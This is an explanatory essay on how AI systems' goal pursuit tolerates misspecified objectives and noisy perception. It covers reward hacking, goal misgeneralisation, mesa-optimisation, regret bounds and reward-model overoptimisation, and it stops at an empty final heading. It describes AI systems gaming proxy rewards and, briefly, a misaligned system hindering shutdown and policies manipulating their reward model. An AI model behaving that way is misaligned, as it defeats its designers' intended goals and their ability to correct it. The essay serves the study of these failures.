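# Robustness of AI systems' goal pursuit to misspecified objectives and noisy perception

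## What does it mean for goal pursuit to tolerate error?

Robustness, in engineering, is a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. For an AI system that pursues a goal, those conditions include the goal itself. Designers have to express what they want in a form a machine can optimise, usually a numerical score, and the score is seldom quite right. The system's information about the world is seldom quite right either, and training on an accurate score can still produce a system that pursues something else. Some of these errors have almost no effect while others ruin the result, and it is often hard to tell in advance which are which.

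Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes that it is impractical to write a reward function that fully captures a complex real-world task, and therefore treats the reward as a proxy for the true objective.

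### The basic vocabulary

At any moment, the world of a parcel-delivery robot is in some *state*, which includes where the robot is, what it carries, and which house is which. The robot takes an *action*, such as turning left or putting down a parcel, and the state changes, partly by chance. An *observation* is the information the sensors provide about the state, and it can be incomplete or wrong. The simplest models, including the one in Karwowski's paper, leave out observations and let the system act on the true state. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does. It can involve chance, such as ringing the bell at random on half of all visits.

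A *reward* is a number for a single step, say 1 for each parcel. The *return* adds up the rewards of a whole run and counts later ones for less. How much less depends on the *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three parcels at three successive steps are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and a parcel ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. Since chance affects every run, researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average over all possible runs.

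Every policy has two such averages because there are two reward functions. The *intended objective* is what the designer wants, written as a true reward function that usually nobody states in full. The *specified objective*, or proxy, is the reward, test or instruction that the system gets. *Regret* is the value of the best available policy minus the value of the policy in use, both measured by the intended objective. If the best policy gets 20 parcels an hour to the right people and the robot manages 17, the regret is 3 parcels an hour, regardless of the robot's score on the specified objective.

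*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose that before any optimisation the robot, on finding nobody at home, takes the parcel back half the time and leaves it on the step half the time. This starting behaviour is the *reference policy*. After some training on the score, the robot leaves the parcel nine times in ten. For each option, one takes the new probability, multiplies it by the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, and adds up the results:

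0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Identical policies give 0. A robot that always leaves the parcel gives ln 2, about 0.69, which is not large for a complete change in behaviour. KL divergence measures differences in probability, not harm. It is also asymmetric, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Going from the new policy back to the old one gives 0.51. If the robot starts doing something the reference policy never does, such as throwing parcels over hedges, the divergence is infinite, however rarely it happens.

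### Three places where error enters

Suppose the delivery company scores the robot on parcels left per hour. That is close to what the company wants, and on most days a robot that leaves more parcels is a better robot. But the score counts parcels left anywhere, so a policy that drops everything at the first gate beats one that finds the right house and rings the bell. The error here is the difference between the intended objective and the specified one. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *reward hacking* or specification gaming, which means getting a high score by means the designer did not intend.

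The robot's camera also misreads some house numbers, taking a 1 for a 7. This error is in what the robot observes, so a parcel for number 11 can end up at number 17 even if the score is flawless and the policy sensible. The harm from this *observation noise* is usually scattered and roughly proportional to the number of misreadings. But if the company computes the score from the same camera, the misreadings also become errors in the score. Training then favours any behaviour that makes the camera err in ways that raise the score, such as leaving a whole load at one badly lit door that the camera reads as many different addresses.

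To see the third kind of error, suppose the company has repaired both faults, so the score counts only parcels left at the right address and the camera reads every number. The company trains the robot on an estate where every correct door happens to be blue and the neighbouring doors are not. "Go to the addressed door" and "go to the blue door" earn the same reward there, so the training favours neither. On a street with a single blue door, the robot may then carry everybody's parcels to that one house. This error is a mismatch between the specified objective and the goal learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) stresses that it can occur even when the specification is correct. It appears under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use.

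The three can occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an imperfectly specified goal that also generalises badly in use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recognises only two sources of misalignment, an incorrect specification and an underspecified one, meaning that several goals fit it equally well on the training data. There is a fair reason to leave faulty perception off that list, since a robot that misreads a number is mistaken about the world and its goal may be fine. But the parcel is still lost, so anyone counting lost value rather than assigning blame has to include perception.

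According to Analytics India Magazine, DeepMind researchers have also used different terms: the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint) and the revealed specification (the behaviour). The first two match the intended and specified objectives. The revealed specification only roughly matches the learned goal, because a camera fault also affects behaviour.

### Outer and inner alignment

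The terms *outer alignment* and *inner alignment*, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), cover two of the same gaps. The paper treats training as a search through possible settings of a neural network, which keeps those that do well on a *base objective*, the paper's term for the specified objective. Sometimes the resulting network also runs a search of its own, for instance over plans, and ranks the plans by an objective represented inside it. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below") and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training, rather than one a programmer wrote.

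Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, and inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The blue doors closely resemble a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, in which every door in a set of training mazes is red. An agent trained there may later head for blue doors, as intended, or for red things that aren't doors. Hubinger and colleagues also draw an analogy to biological evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet human brains have different objectives, and people decide not to have children. They rely little on this analogy and say it wouldn't survive intense scrutiny.

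Later usage of "inner alignment" is looser than in the 2019 paper, where the term applies to systems that search internally for something. Not every trained system does this. A thing can serve a purpose without optimising, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle. The delivery robot might only have reflexes that steer it towards blue, in which case it has no mesa-objective to be misaligned. It would still be a case of *goal misgeneralisation*, because that term describes behaviour: the system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though the training objective was correct.

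### Tolerance as a relation

A system's pursuit of a goal tolerates an error if little intended value is lost as a result. This depends on the size and kind of the error and on the *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly the system's behaviour is selected for a high score on the specified objective. The same error can be harmless at one pressure and ruinous at another, so it makes little sense to call a system "tolerant of error" without specifying both the error and the pressure.

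The size of an error in a reward function is harder to measure than it looks. If the company awards 10 points per parcel instead of the intended 1, every number in the reward function is wrong, but the same policies still come out on top. Karwowski's group therefore treats each reward function as a vector with one component for every state-action pair. After discarding differences that cannot affect the expected returns of policies, they measure the angle between the intended and actual reward vectors. The angle is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

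Karwowski and colleagues use an adjustable parameter to control optimisation pressure. In one version, they give the system a bonus for acting at random. As they shrink the bonus to almost nothing, the policy moves from near-random behaviour to maximising the specified reward. KL divergence from a reference policy can serve a similar purpose, since it measures how far optimisation has moved the behaviour.

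Lost value also comes in two easily confused forms. Regret compares a policy with the best one available. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the specified score still rises while intended value falls, so it is naturally measured against the best point the same system reached earlier. A robot that improves steadily and levels off at 17 good deliveries out of a possible 20 has regret but no overoptimisation. A robot that reaches 17 and then falls to 5 with further training has both.

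Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. His original remark, from 1975, concerned monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the law as an effect that amplifies misspecification, which is the relevant sense here. A discrepancy too small to notice under light optimization pressure matters more as the pressure rises. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that intended value will rise at first and then fall. With the parcel score, for example, light pressure would improve the robot's behavior by teaching it to stop dawdling, but heavy pressure would lead it to discover the first gate.

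"Law" is too strong a word, though. Karwowski's group simulated small worlds (grids, random mazes of states, trees) and blended pairs of random reward functions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimizing the proxy harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This percentage shouldn't be generalized far, because it depends on how the group sampled its worlds and rewards, and companies don't pick reward functions at random. The experiments do show that the downturn is common but not inevitable.

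The kind of error helps to decide which way things go. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, strip the problem down to one line: the proxy equals the goal plus an error. They model optimisation as looking only at cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold, and then raise the threshold without limit. Four things can happen:

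- With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays correlated with the goal and the goal climbs to its maximum.
- In the benign case the correlation fades to nothing, yet the goal still climbs to its maximum.
- In the weak case the goal stays stuck below some ceiling short of its maximum.
- In the strong case it falls to its minimum.

If goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. When selecting for high proxy values, about four fifths of the proxy's value then comes from the goal. The proxy no longer separates excellent outcomes from slightly better ones, but selecting for it still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct an example of the strong case. The error there has a heavy tail, so enormous values occur far more often than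 under a bell curve, and it tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting for a high proxy then mostly selects for a huge error, and the expected goal shrinks towards zero. Making the error smaller in scale doesn't prevent this. Both results assume unlimited selection pressure. Real training stops at some point, so the results don't show how close a given system will get to either limit.

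### Failing, and succeeding at the wrong thing

Regret measures how much value a system loses, but not how the system loses it. A robot that gets stuck in a hedge on an unfamiliar street has the same regret as one that crosses the street smoothly and stacks every parcel at the blue door, because neither delivers any parcels correctly. Most people would still worry more about the second robot, or about a more powerful machine like it.

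Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed treating robustness as two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Capabilities that hold up in new situations are only good if the objective holds up as well, a condition that a single scale of robustness leaves out. For some systems, total confusion might be preferable to skilled pursuit of the wrong objective, since a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later trained agents that stayed capable in new situations but pursued the wrong objective.

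The distinction matters in practice because the usual remedy for one failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using learned models of reward and of how the world responds to its actions. Improving the world model should reduce incompetence, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make the outcome worse because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

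It is unclear whether anyone can cleanly separate failures of capability from failures of objective. Mikulik conceded that neither kind of robustness had an obvious measure. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, a reader asked for a failure of capability that couldn't equally count as a failure of objective, and the examples offered were hard to classify. If an observer assumes that a planner that makes mistakes plans perfectly, and infers its reward function from its behaviour, the result will differ from the one its designers put in, and the planner will seem to have pursued it without error. The reply was that this argument goes too far, because observers can study more than one run of behaviour. They can retrain the system a little, or change its instructions, and see what happens. For the robot, an easy test would be to repaint the doors and see whether the deliveries follow the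 colour.

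## When does a small error in the objective cause only a small loss?

There is a reassuring guarantee here, and it takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the specified reward differs from the intended reward by at most ε, some small number, in every state and for every action. Then the policy that is best by the specified reward has a regret of at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, go through both steps of the argument.

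The first step takes a single policy and scores it by both rewards. At each moment the two scores differ by at most ε, and later moments count for less, so the two returns differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

The second step compares the policy that is best under the true reward with the policy that is best under the specified reward. The first policy's value under the specified reward can be too low by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the second's can be too high by at most the same amount. Since the second policy scores at least as high as the first on the specified reward, its true value can be at most 2ε/(1 − γ) lower.

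Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward error is at most ε = 0.01 per step, and the discount factor is γ = 0.99. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The error changes the estimated return of any policy by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. The system can therefore overestimate the policy it chooses by at most 1 and underestimate the best policy by at most 1, so its regret is at most 2 out of 100. This proportion is the same for any γ, because the maximum return and the regret bound both grow with 1/(1 − γ).

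The figure of 2 cannot be lowered without further assumptions. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two rounds, one worth 0.51 per step and the other 0.49, but both score 0.50. The robot may then settle permanently on the worse round, losing 0.02 per step and 2 in total.

So errors in the reward add up over time but don't compound. Errors about how the world works are worse. If the robot's model of the world sends half a per cent of the probability to the wrong next state at each step, Lobel and Parr's bound allows the predicted value of a single policy to be off by about 33 out of 100, against 1 for the reward error above. Small errors in a system's estimates of long-run value can also have large effects. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound, proved by Singh and Yee in 1994, under which a 1% error in those estimates can produce up to a 198% error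 in the value of the policy. The survey describes this as pessimistic but finite. But if rewards can't be negative, the loss can't exceed 100%, so the bound gives no useful guarantee at that size of error.

Even an error in the reward is small only in comparison with what a good policy earns per step. The maximum of 100 assumes that the robot could earn 1 at every step. A robot that delivers one parcel every fifty steps, at 1 per parcel, has a return of about 2, and an ε of 0.01 is then enough for it to lose all of that. For example, a score that added 0.01 for every step of standing still and subtracted 0.01 for every step of work would rate idling and delivering about equally. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example, in which any reward function is multiplied by a tiny number to make one new reward function, and by minus that number to make another. The two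 are extremely close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. A system trained on the wrong one may lose everything it could have earned, but the bound still holds because such tiny rewards leave very little to lose.

### Small on average is not small everywhere

The proof requires the error to be small in every state and for every action. In practice, developers can rarely check a reward in every state. They can measure its average error on a dataset, but that average can be small even when the error is large in some states.

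Suppose the robot spends one in every 1,000 training steps in a loading bay. Nothing useful happens there, so the intended reward is 0, but a faulty counter gives 1 per step. The score is exact everywhere else, so its average error on the training data is 0.001, ten times smaller than the ε of the worked example. If making deliveries earns 0.9 per step, for a return of 90, a robot that parks in the bay scores 100 and delivers nothing. An optimiser that finds the bay will therefore choose it and lose the entire intended return of 90.

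The counter is as faulty as before, but the robot now meets the fault at practically every step instead of one step in a thousand. A version of the earlier proof allows for this. The regret is at most the average error met by the best policy under the true objective, plus the average error met by the chosen policy, all divided by 1 − γ. Both averages give later steps less weight, as the return does. The first average may well be small if the training data contains a lot of good behaviour. The second is more of a problem, because the faulty score itself picks the policy used to compute it.

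The damage also depends on the layout of the world. If the robot had to leave the bay after one step and needed fifty steps to return, the false reward would total at most about 2.5. The same error, equally rare in the training data, would then do little damage.

Offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, has a standard measure of this problem. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) defines the concentrability coefficient of a policy as the smallest number C such that the policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the data does. For the parked robot, C is roughly 1,000, and multiplying the average error of 0.001 by 1,000 gives the error of 1 per step that the robot actually meets. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) distinguish data that covers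 a single policy from data that covers all of them. Plain maximisation of a learned reward needs good coverage of both the best policy and whichever policy the maximisation picks, which nobody knows in advance.

A regret bound can cover every possible transition (a state, an action and the state that follows), but it may then be very loose. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proved that regret is limited by a distance they call EPIC, which is based on the correlation between two reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions. Their bound contains a coverage factor K, similar to C. If the distribution is uniform, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million, so the bound would guarantee little unless the distance were tiny.

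This is the normal situation for *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method for training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the reward model rates highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made while optimisation concentrates on the kinds of answers where its error is large and systematic. The optimised model may also give answers that were rare or missing in the data. The survey mentions repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike, and concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough.

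### When low training error does bound regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study this gap in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They call it *error-regret mismatch* when a reward model has low expected error on the data distribution but leads to a policy with large regret. They prove one encouraging result and one discouraging one, which differ in whether the data distribution or the error bound is fixed first.

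A low enough expected error does guarantee low regret if the data distribution is fixed first and gives every state-action pair some probability. If the rarest pair makes up a share p of the data, an error of e on any pair adds at least p × e to the average error. An average error of δ therefore means that no pair has an error above δ/p, so the first guarantee applies with δ/p in place of ε. In the loading-bay example, p is at most 1/1,000, so the average error would have to be 0.00001 or less to bring the regret bound back down to 2 out of 100.

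This argument can't be applied to text in practice, because p is so small that no measurement of a reward model will ever be accurate enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 pieces each, so the rarest has a probability of at most 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰.

Fluri and colleagues show that, for any fixed level of expected error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can stay within that error and still make a bad policy optimal. This can happen when a bad policy's states and actions make up only a small share of the data. A reward model can be exactly right on everything else and give the highest reward to whatever the bad policy does. Its expected error is then no greater than that small share, but the bad policy is optimal under that reward model. Such policies are common in large environments. If there are more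 than a thousand bad policies, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state, at least one must account for less than a thousandth of the data, however carefully someone collects it. According to the paper, similar problems persist when training penalises departure from a reference policy, a remedy that a later section takes up.

Both results concern the worst reward model that fits a given error. The discouraging one shows that a harmful reward model with low error exists, but not how often ordinary training would produce it. Ordinary training does not select for the most harmful errors, which is a reason to expect typical losses to be smaller than the worst case. I would not rely on this too heavily, because the second stage of the process searches for high scores and can find unearned ones.

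### Measuring error by its effect on policies

So far the error has been the difference between two numbers. This is a poor guide to the loss in the other direction too, because a large difference can be harmless. Suppose the company pays the robot a bonus of 50 for entering a street and takes the bonus back, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. Nearly every reward near that street is now badly wrong, but the payments cancel over a run. What remains depends only on where the robot started, so no policy gains on any other. Researchers call this *potential shaping*, and it can make ε arbitrarily large without causing any loss.

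A policy that performs well is weak evidence that the reward behind it is right. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the system chooses it and has zero regret. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the system chooses C, the user's least preferred option.

The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues are designed to avoid these defects. Like the angle that Karwowski's group measures, they ignore differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping and scale. They also bound worst-case regret from both above and below. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) therefore describes a small STARC distance as both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with that property must agree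 with STARC up to constant factors.

One drawback of a STARC distance is that it depends on how the environment responds to actions, so two rewards that are close in one environment may be far apart in another. EPIC was designed to avoid that dependence, and Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could set a lower limit on regret in every environment. If actions have no effect, all policies do equally well, and the regret is zero even for an absurd reward. Computing either distance exactly also requires the intended reward. That is possible in a benchmark with a known true reward, but elsewhere the distances are mostly useful for theory or for comparing one learned reward with another.

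### Proxies that can never mislead

A proxy might leave out a great deal, and so not be close to the intended reward, yet never reverse its ranking of two policies. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this idea. Two reward functions are *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and a change of policy that increases the proxy reward never decreases the intended reward. The definition allows ties, so the proxy may rank two policies equally even when the designer prefers one.

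Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because whenever it scores one set of clean rooms above another, the owner likes that set at least as much. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the bedroom and kitchen. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

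But this works only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it chooses at random, even the better proxy fails. For example, one policy might clean the attic half the time and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0.4, but the owner prefers the second, 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one reward while lowering the other. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every unhackable pair is either equivalent, meaning that both rewards rank all policies identically, or trivial, meaning that one of the rewards gives all policies the same value. Such a constant reward can't mislead a robot, because it gives the robot nothing to learn from.

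The proof is simplest if policies may remember the past. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is trivial. Then some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. By tossing a weighted coin at the start of each run, the robot can play the best policy with any chosen probability and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy is as good as one of these mixtures by the intended reward, and as good as one of them by the proxy. Suppose a policy matches the mixture that plays the best policy 60% of the time by the intended reward, but the 40% mixture by the proxy. The 50% mixture is then better than this policy by the proxy and worse by the intended reward, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture by both rewards, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

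A policy that depends only on the current state can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts for each state-action pair. Its expected return is the sum of each count times the reward for that pair, so each reward function defines a direction in this space. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The pair of reward functions is therefore hackable wherever the available policies leave room to step in any direction.

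That condition is easy to meet. The result still holds under several natural restrictions, such as considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy or only those that are nearly deterministic. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, adds the restriction to policies close to a given base policy.

With a finite set of policies, by contrast, every intended reward has a proxy that is unhackable, not trivial and not equivalent, as long as at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts. One way to find such a proxy is to change the reward function gradually towards another that reverses the order of some two policies, and to stop at the tie just before the order flips, since a tie is not a reversal. The deterministic policies of a finite world form a finite set, which is why the attic-and-bedroom proxy worked at first.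 There may be little room for simplification, though. In a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could give two of them equal value, but that giving three equal value always made all four equal. According to the forum summary, the finite result probably won't help much in practice, since it essentially relies on a proxy that is a slight perturbation of the original reward.

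### Hackable, but by how much?

Knowing that a reward is hackable doesn't tell us how large the loss from optimizing it would be. In the worked example above, the specified reward is within 0.01 of the intended one everywhere. It is almost certainly hackable, but its regret is at most 2 out of 100. The 2022 paper argues that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that they are almost certainly hackable is well supported, but it doesn't follow that they cannot be safely optimized, if "safely" means at a small loss.

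Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts every pair of policies that the proxy and true rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that no training run would ever encounter. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it does no harm that the dishwashing score would fail to reward it. They suggest weaker definitions that would ignore differences below some size or count how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. Experiments by Karwowski's group give some idea of how much the strict definition overstates the risk. Practically any two reward functions drawn at random are hackable, but the downturn appeared in only about a fifth of the group's experiments with random proxies.

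The uniform bound applies to the policy that is best by the specified reward, but real training may stop well short of that policy or take a very long time to reach it. Some errors in the reward can help during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs in proportion to how well they score. With a perfectly accurate reward, a mediocre output can gain probability early on and stall progress towards the best output for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output a low reward avoids the stall, and this error can be as large as the whole difference between a mediocre output and a worthless one. The opposite mistake, giving a bad output a mediocre reward, can slow training down even without reward hacking. The theorem needs particular starting conditions and treats the outputs as unrelated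 to one another, so it is not a method for designing rewards.

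## What happens when a slightly wrong objective is optimised harder?

Harder selection can cause trouble even when the score is unbiased. Suppose the delivery company tests ten policies, each of which actually delivers 10 parcels an hour. Each test result has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The company picks the policy with the best result, which is 11.5 on average. With 100 policies the best result averages 12.5, and with 1,000 it averages 13.2, but the chosen policy still delivers 10. This is the *optimiser's curse*, which arises because choosing the highest of many noisy estimates also selects for a large error.

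In this example the company loses nothing except its illusions, because all the policies were equally good. If they differ, selection picks up real quality and luck together. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a proxy that equals the true reward plus unrelated noise. When both follow bell curves, the expected true value rises with the proxy at the rate

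(variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

This is where the four fifths in the earlier bell-curve example came from, with variances of 4 and 1. Noise of this kind wastes some of the optimisation pressure, but it never makes additional pressure harmful.

A standard correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. This changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values vary around 10 with a variance of 1. A score of 14 from a hasty test, with an error variance of 4, shrinks to 10.8, while a score of 13 from a careful test, with an error variance of 0.25, shrinks only to 12.4, so the company should choose the option that scored 13.

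### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The optimiser's curse is an instance of what *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls *regressional* Goodhart, where the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* illustrates it with drafting basketball players by height alone, and says it is the easiest form to beat, using the correction above. Manheim and Garrabrant name three other kinds. Gao and colleagues use the example of a chatbot's answer length, which helps to explain two of them.

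In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so a reward model learns that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't advance the goal. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative, even at a moderate length. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises *adversarial* Goodhart as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. Gao and colleagues include cases where a policy actively manipulates its own reward model, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

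The categories overlap, and a single training run can involve several of them. Extremal effects deserve the most attention here because they can make a helpful proxy harmful as optimisation pressure rises. According to *Embedded Agency*, they are also harder to anticipate than regressional effects because behaviour changes sharply, and does so outside the range where anyone has checked the correlation.

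### A downturn with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) presents a small example in which a language model can give three answers to a prompt. The specified reward is 60% true value and 40% some spurious feature. The third answer is rare and has a lot of the spurious feature.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
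| True value | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Specified reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

This is a good proxy by the usual checks. Its correlation with true value, weighted by the starting probabilities, is about 0.88. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and only one answer in fifty reveals a flaw.

Optimisation multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the ideal outcome of training with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β therefore means more pressure. At β = 0.1, for instance, answer 1 gains on answer 2 by a factor of exp(0.14/0.1), about 4, while answer 3 gains on answer 1 by only exp(0.02/0.1), about 1.2. Gans gives the true value at the start and in the limit, and the rest of this table follows from the formula:

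| β | Probability of answer 3 | Mean specified reward | Mean true value | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 | 2.30 |
| towards 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 | 3.91 |

As β decreases down the table, the specified reward keeps rising. True value rises until β is about 0.035 and then falls, and below a β of about 0.008 the optimised model is worse than the original. Mild optimisation acts mainly on the large reward difference between answers 1 and 2, which the proxy ranks correctly. Once answer 2 has almost disappeared, the only difference left to exploit is the 0.02 between answers 1 and 3, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order. After true value peaks, it falls by about 0.46 while the specified reward gains about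 0.02.

This is consistent with the guarantee in the previous section, which requires the error to be small everywhere. Here the specified reward is off by 0.28 on answer 1 and by 0.24 in the other direction on answer 3. So for a single step, the guarantee allows a regret of up to 0.56, and the actual regret is 0.5. The correlation of 0.88, like an average error on training data, describes only the answers the model gave before optimisation.

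### The overoptimisation curves

Measuring such a curve for a real language model would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

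They applied pressure in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the language model alone, draws n answers, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases they measured how far the behaviour had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the conventional formula for the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The gain in gold score, R, fitted these curves, with constants a and b that differ between the two methods:

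best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao's group found these formulas by trial and error, which is a reason for caution, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and it held when they later tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is probably wrong near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

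Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data helped too, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even large proxies did little better than chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than one might expect, though the experiment compared only two sizes. The model with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

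KL divergence turned out to be a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, so the divergence that is safe under one method is an unreliable guide to what is safe under the other. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike.

Gao and colleagues attribute the part of the shortfall that shows up in the coefficient a to regressional Goodhart, and the downturn mostly to extremal Goodhart. That fits the mathematics, since normally distributed noise alone can't produce a downturn, but the experiments don't separate the two effects. A more serious limitation is that the gold model only stands in for human judgement. The curves measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but a real system also has to deal with any difference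 between its labels and what people want.

The models are now old, but the curve has had the same shape in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model straight from people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that the models were not exploiting length alone.

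### How much pressure the data can support

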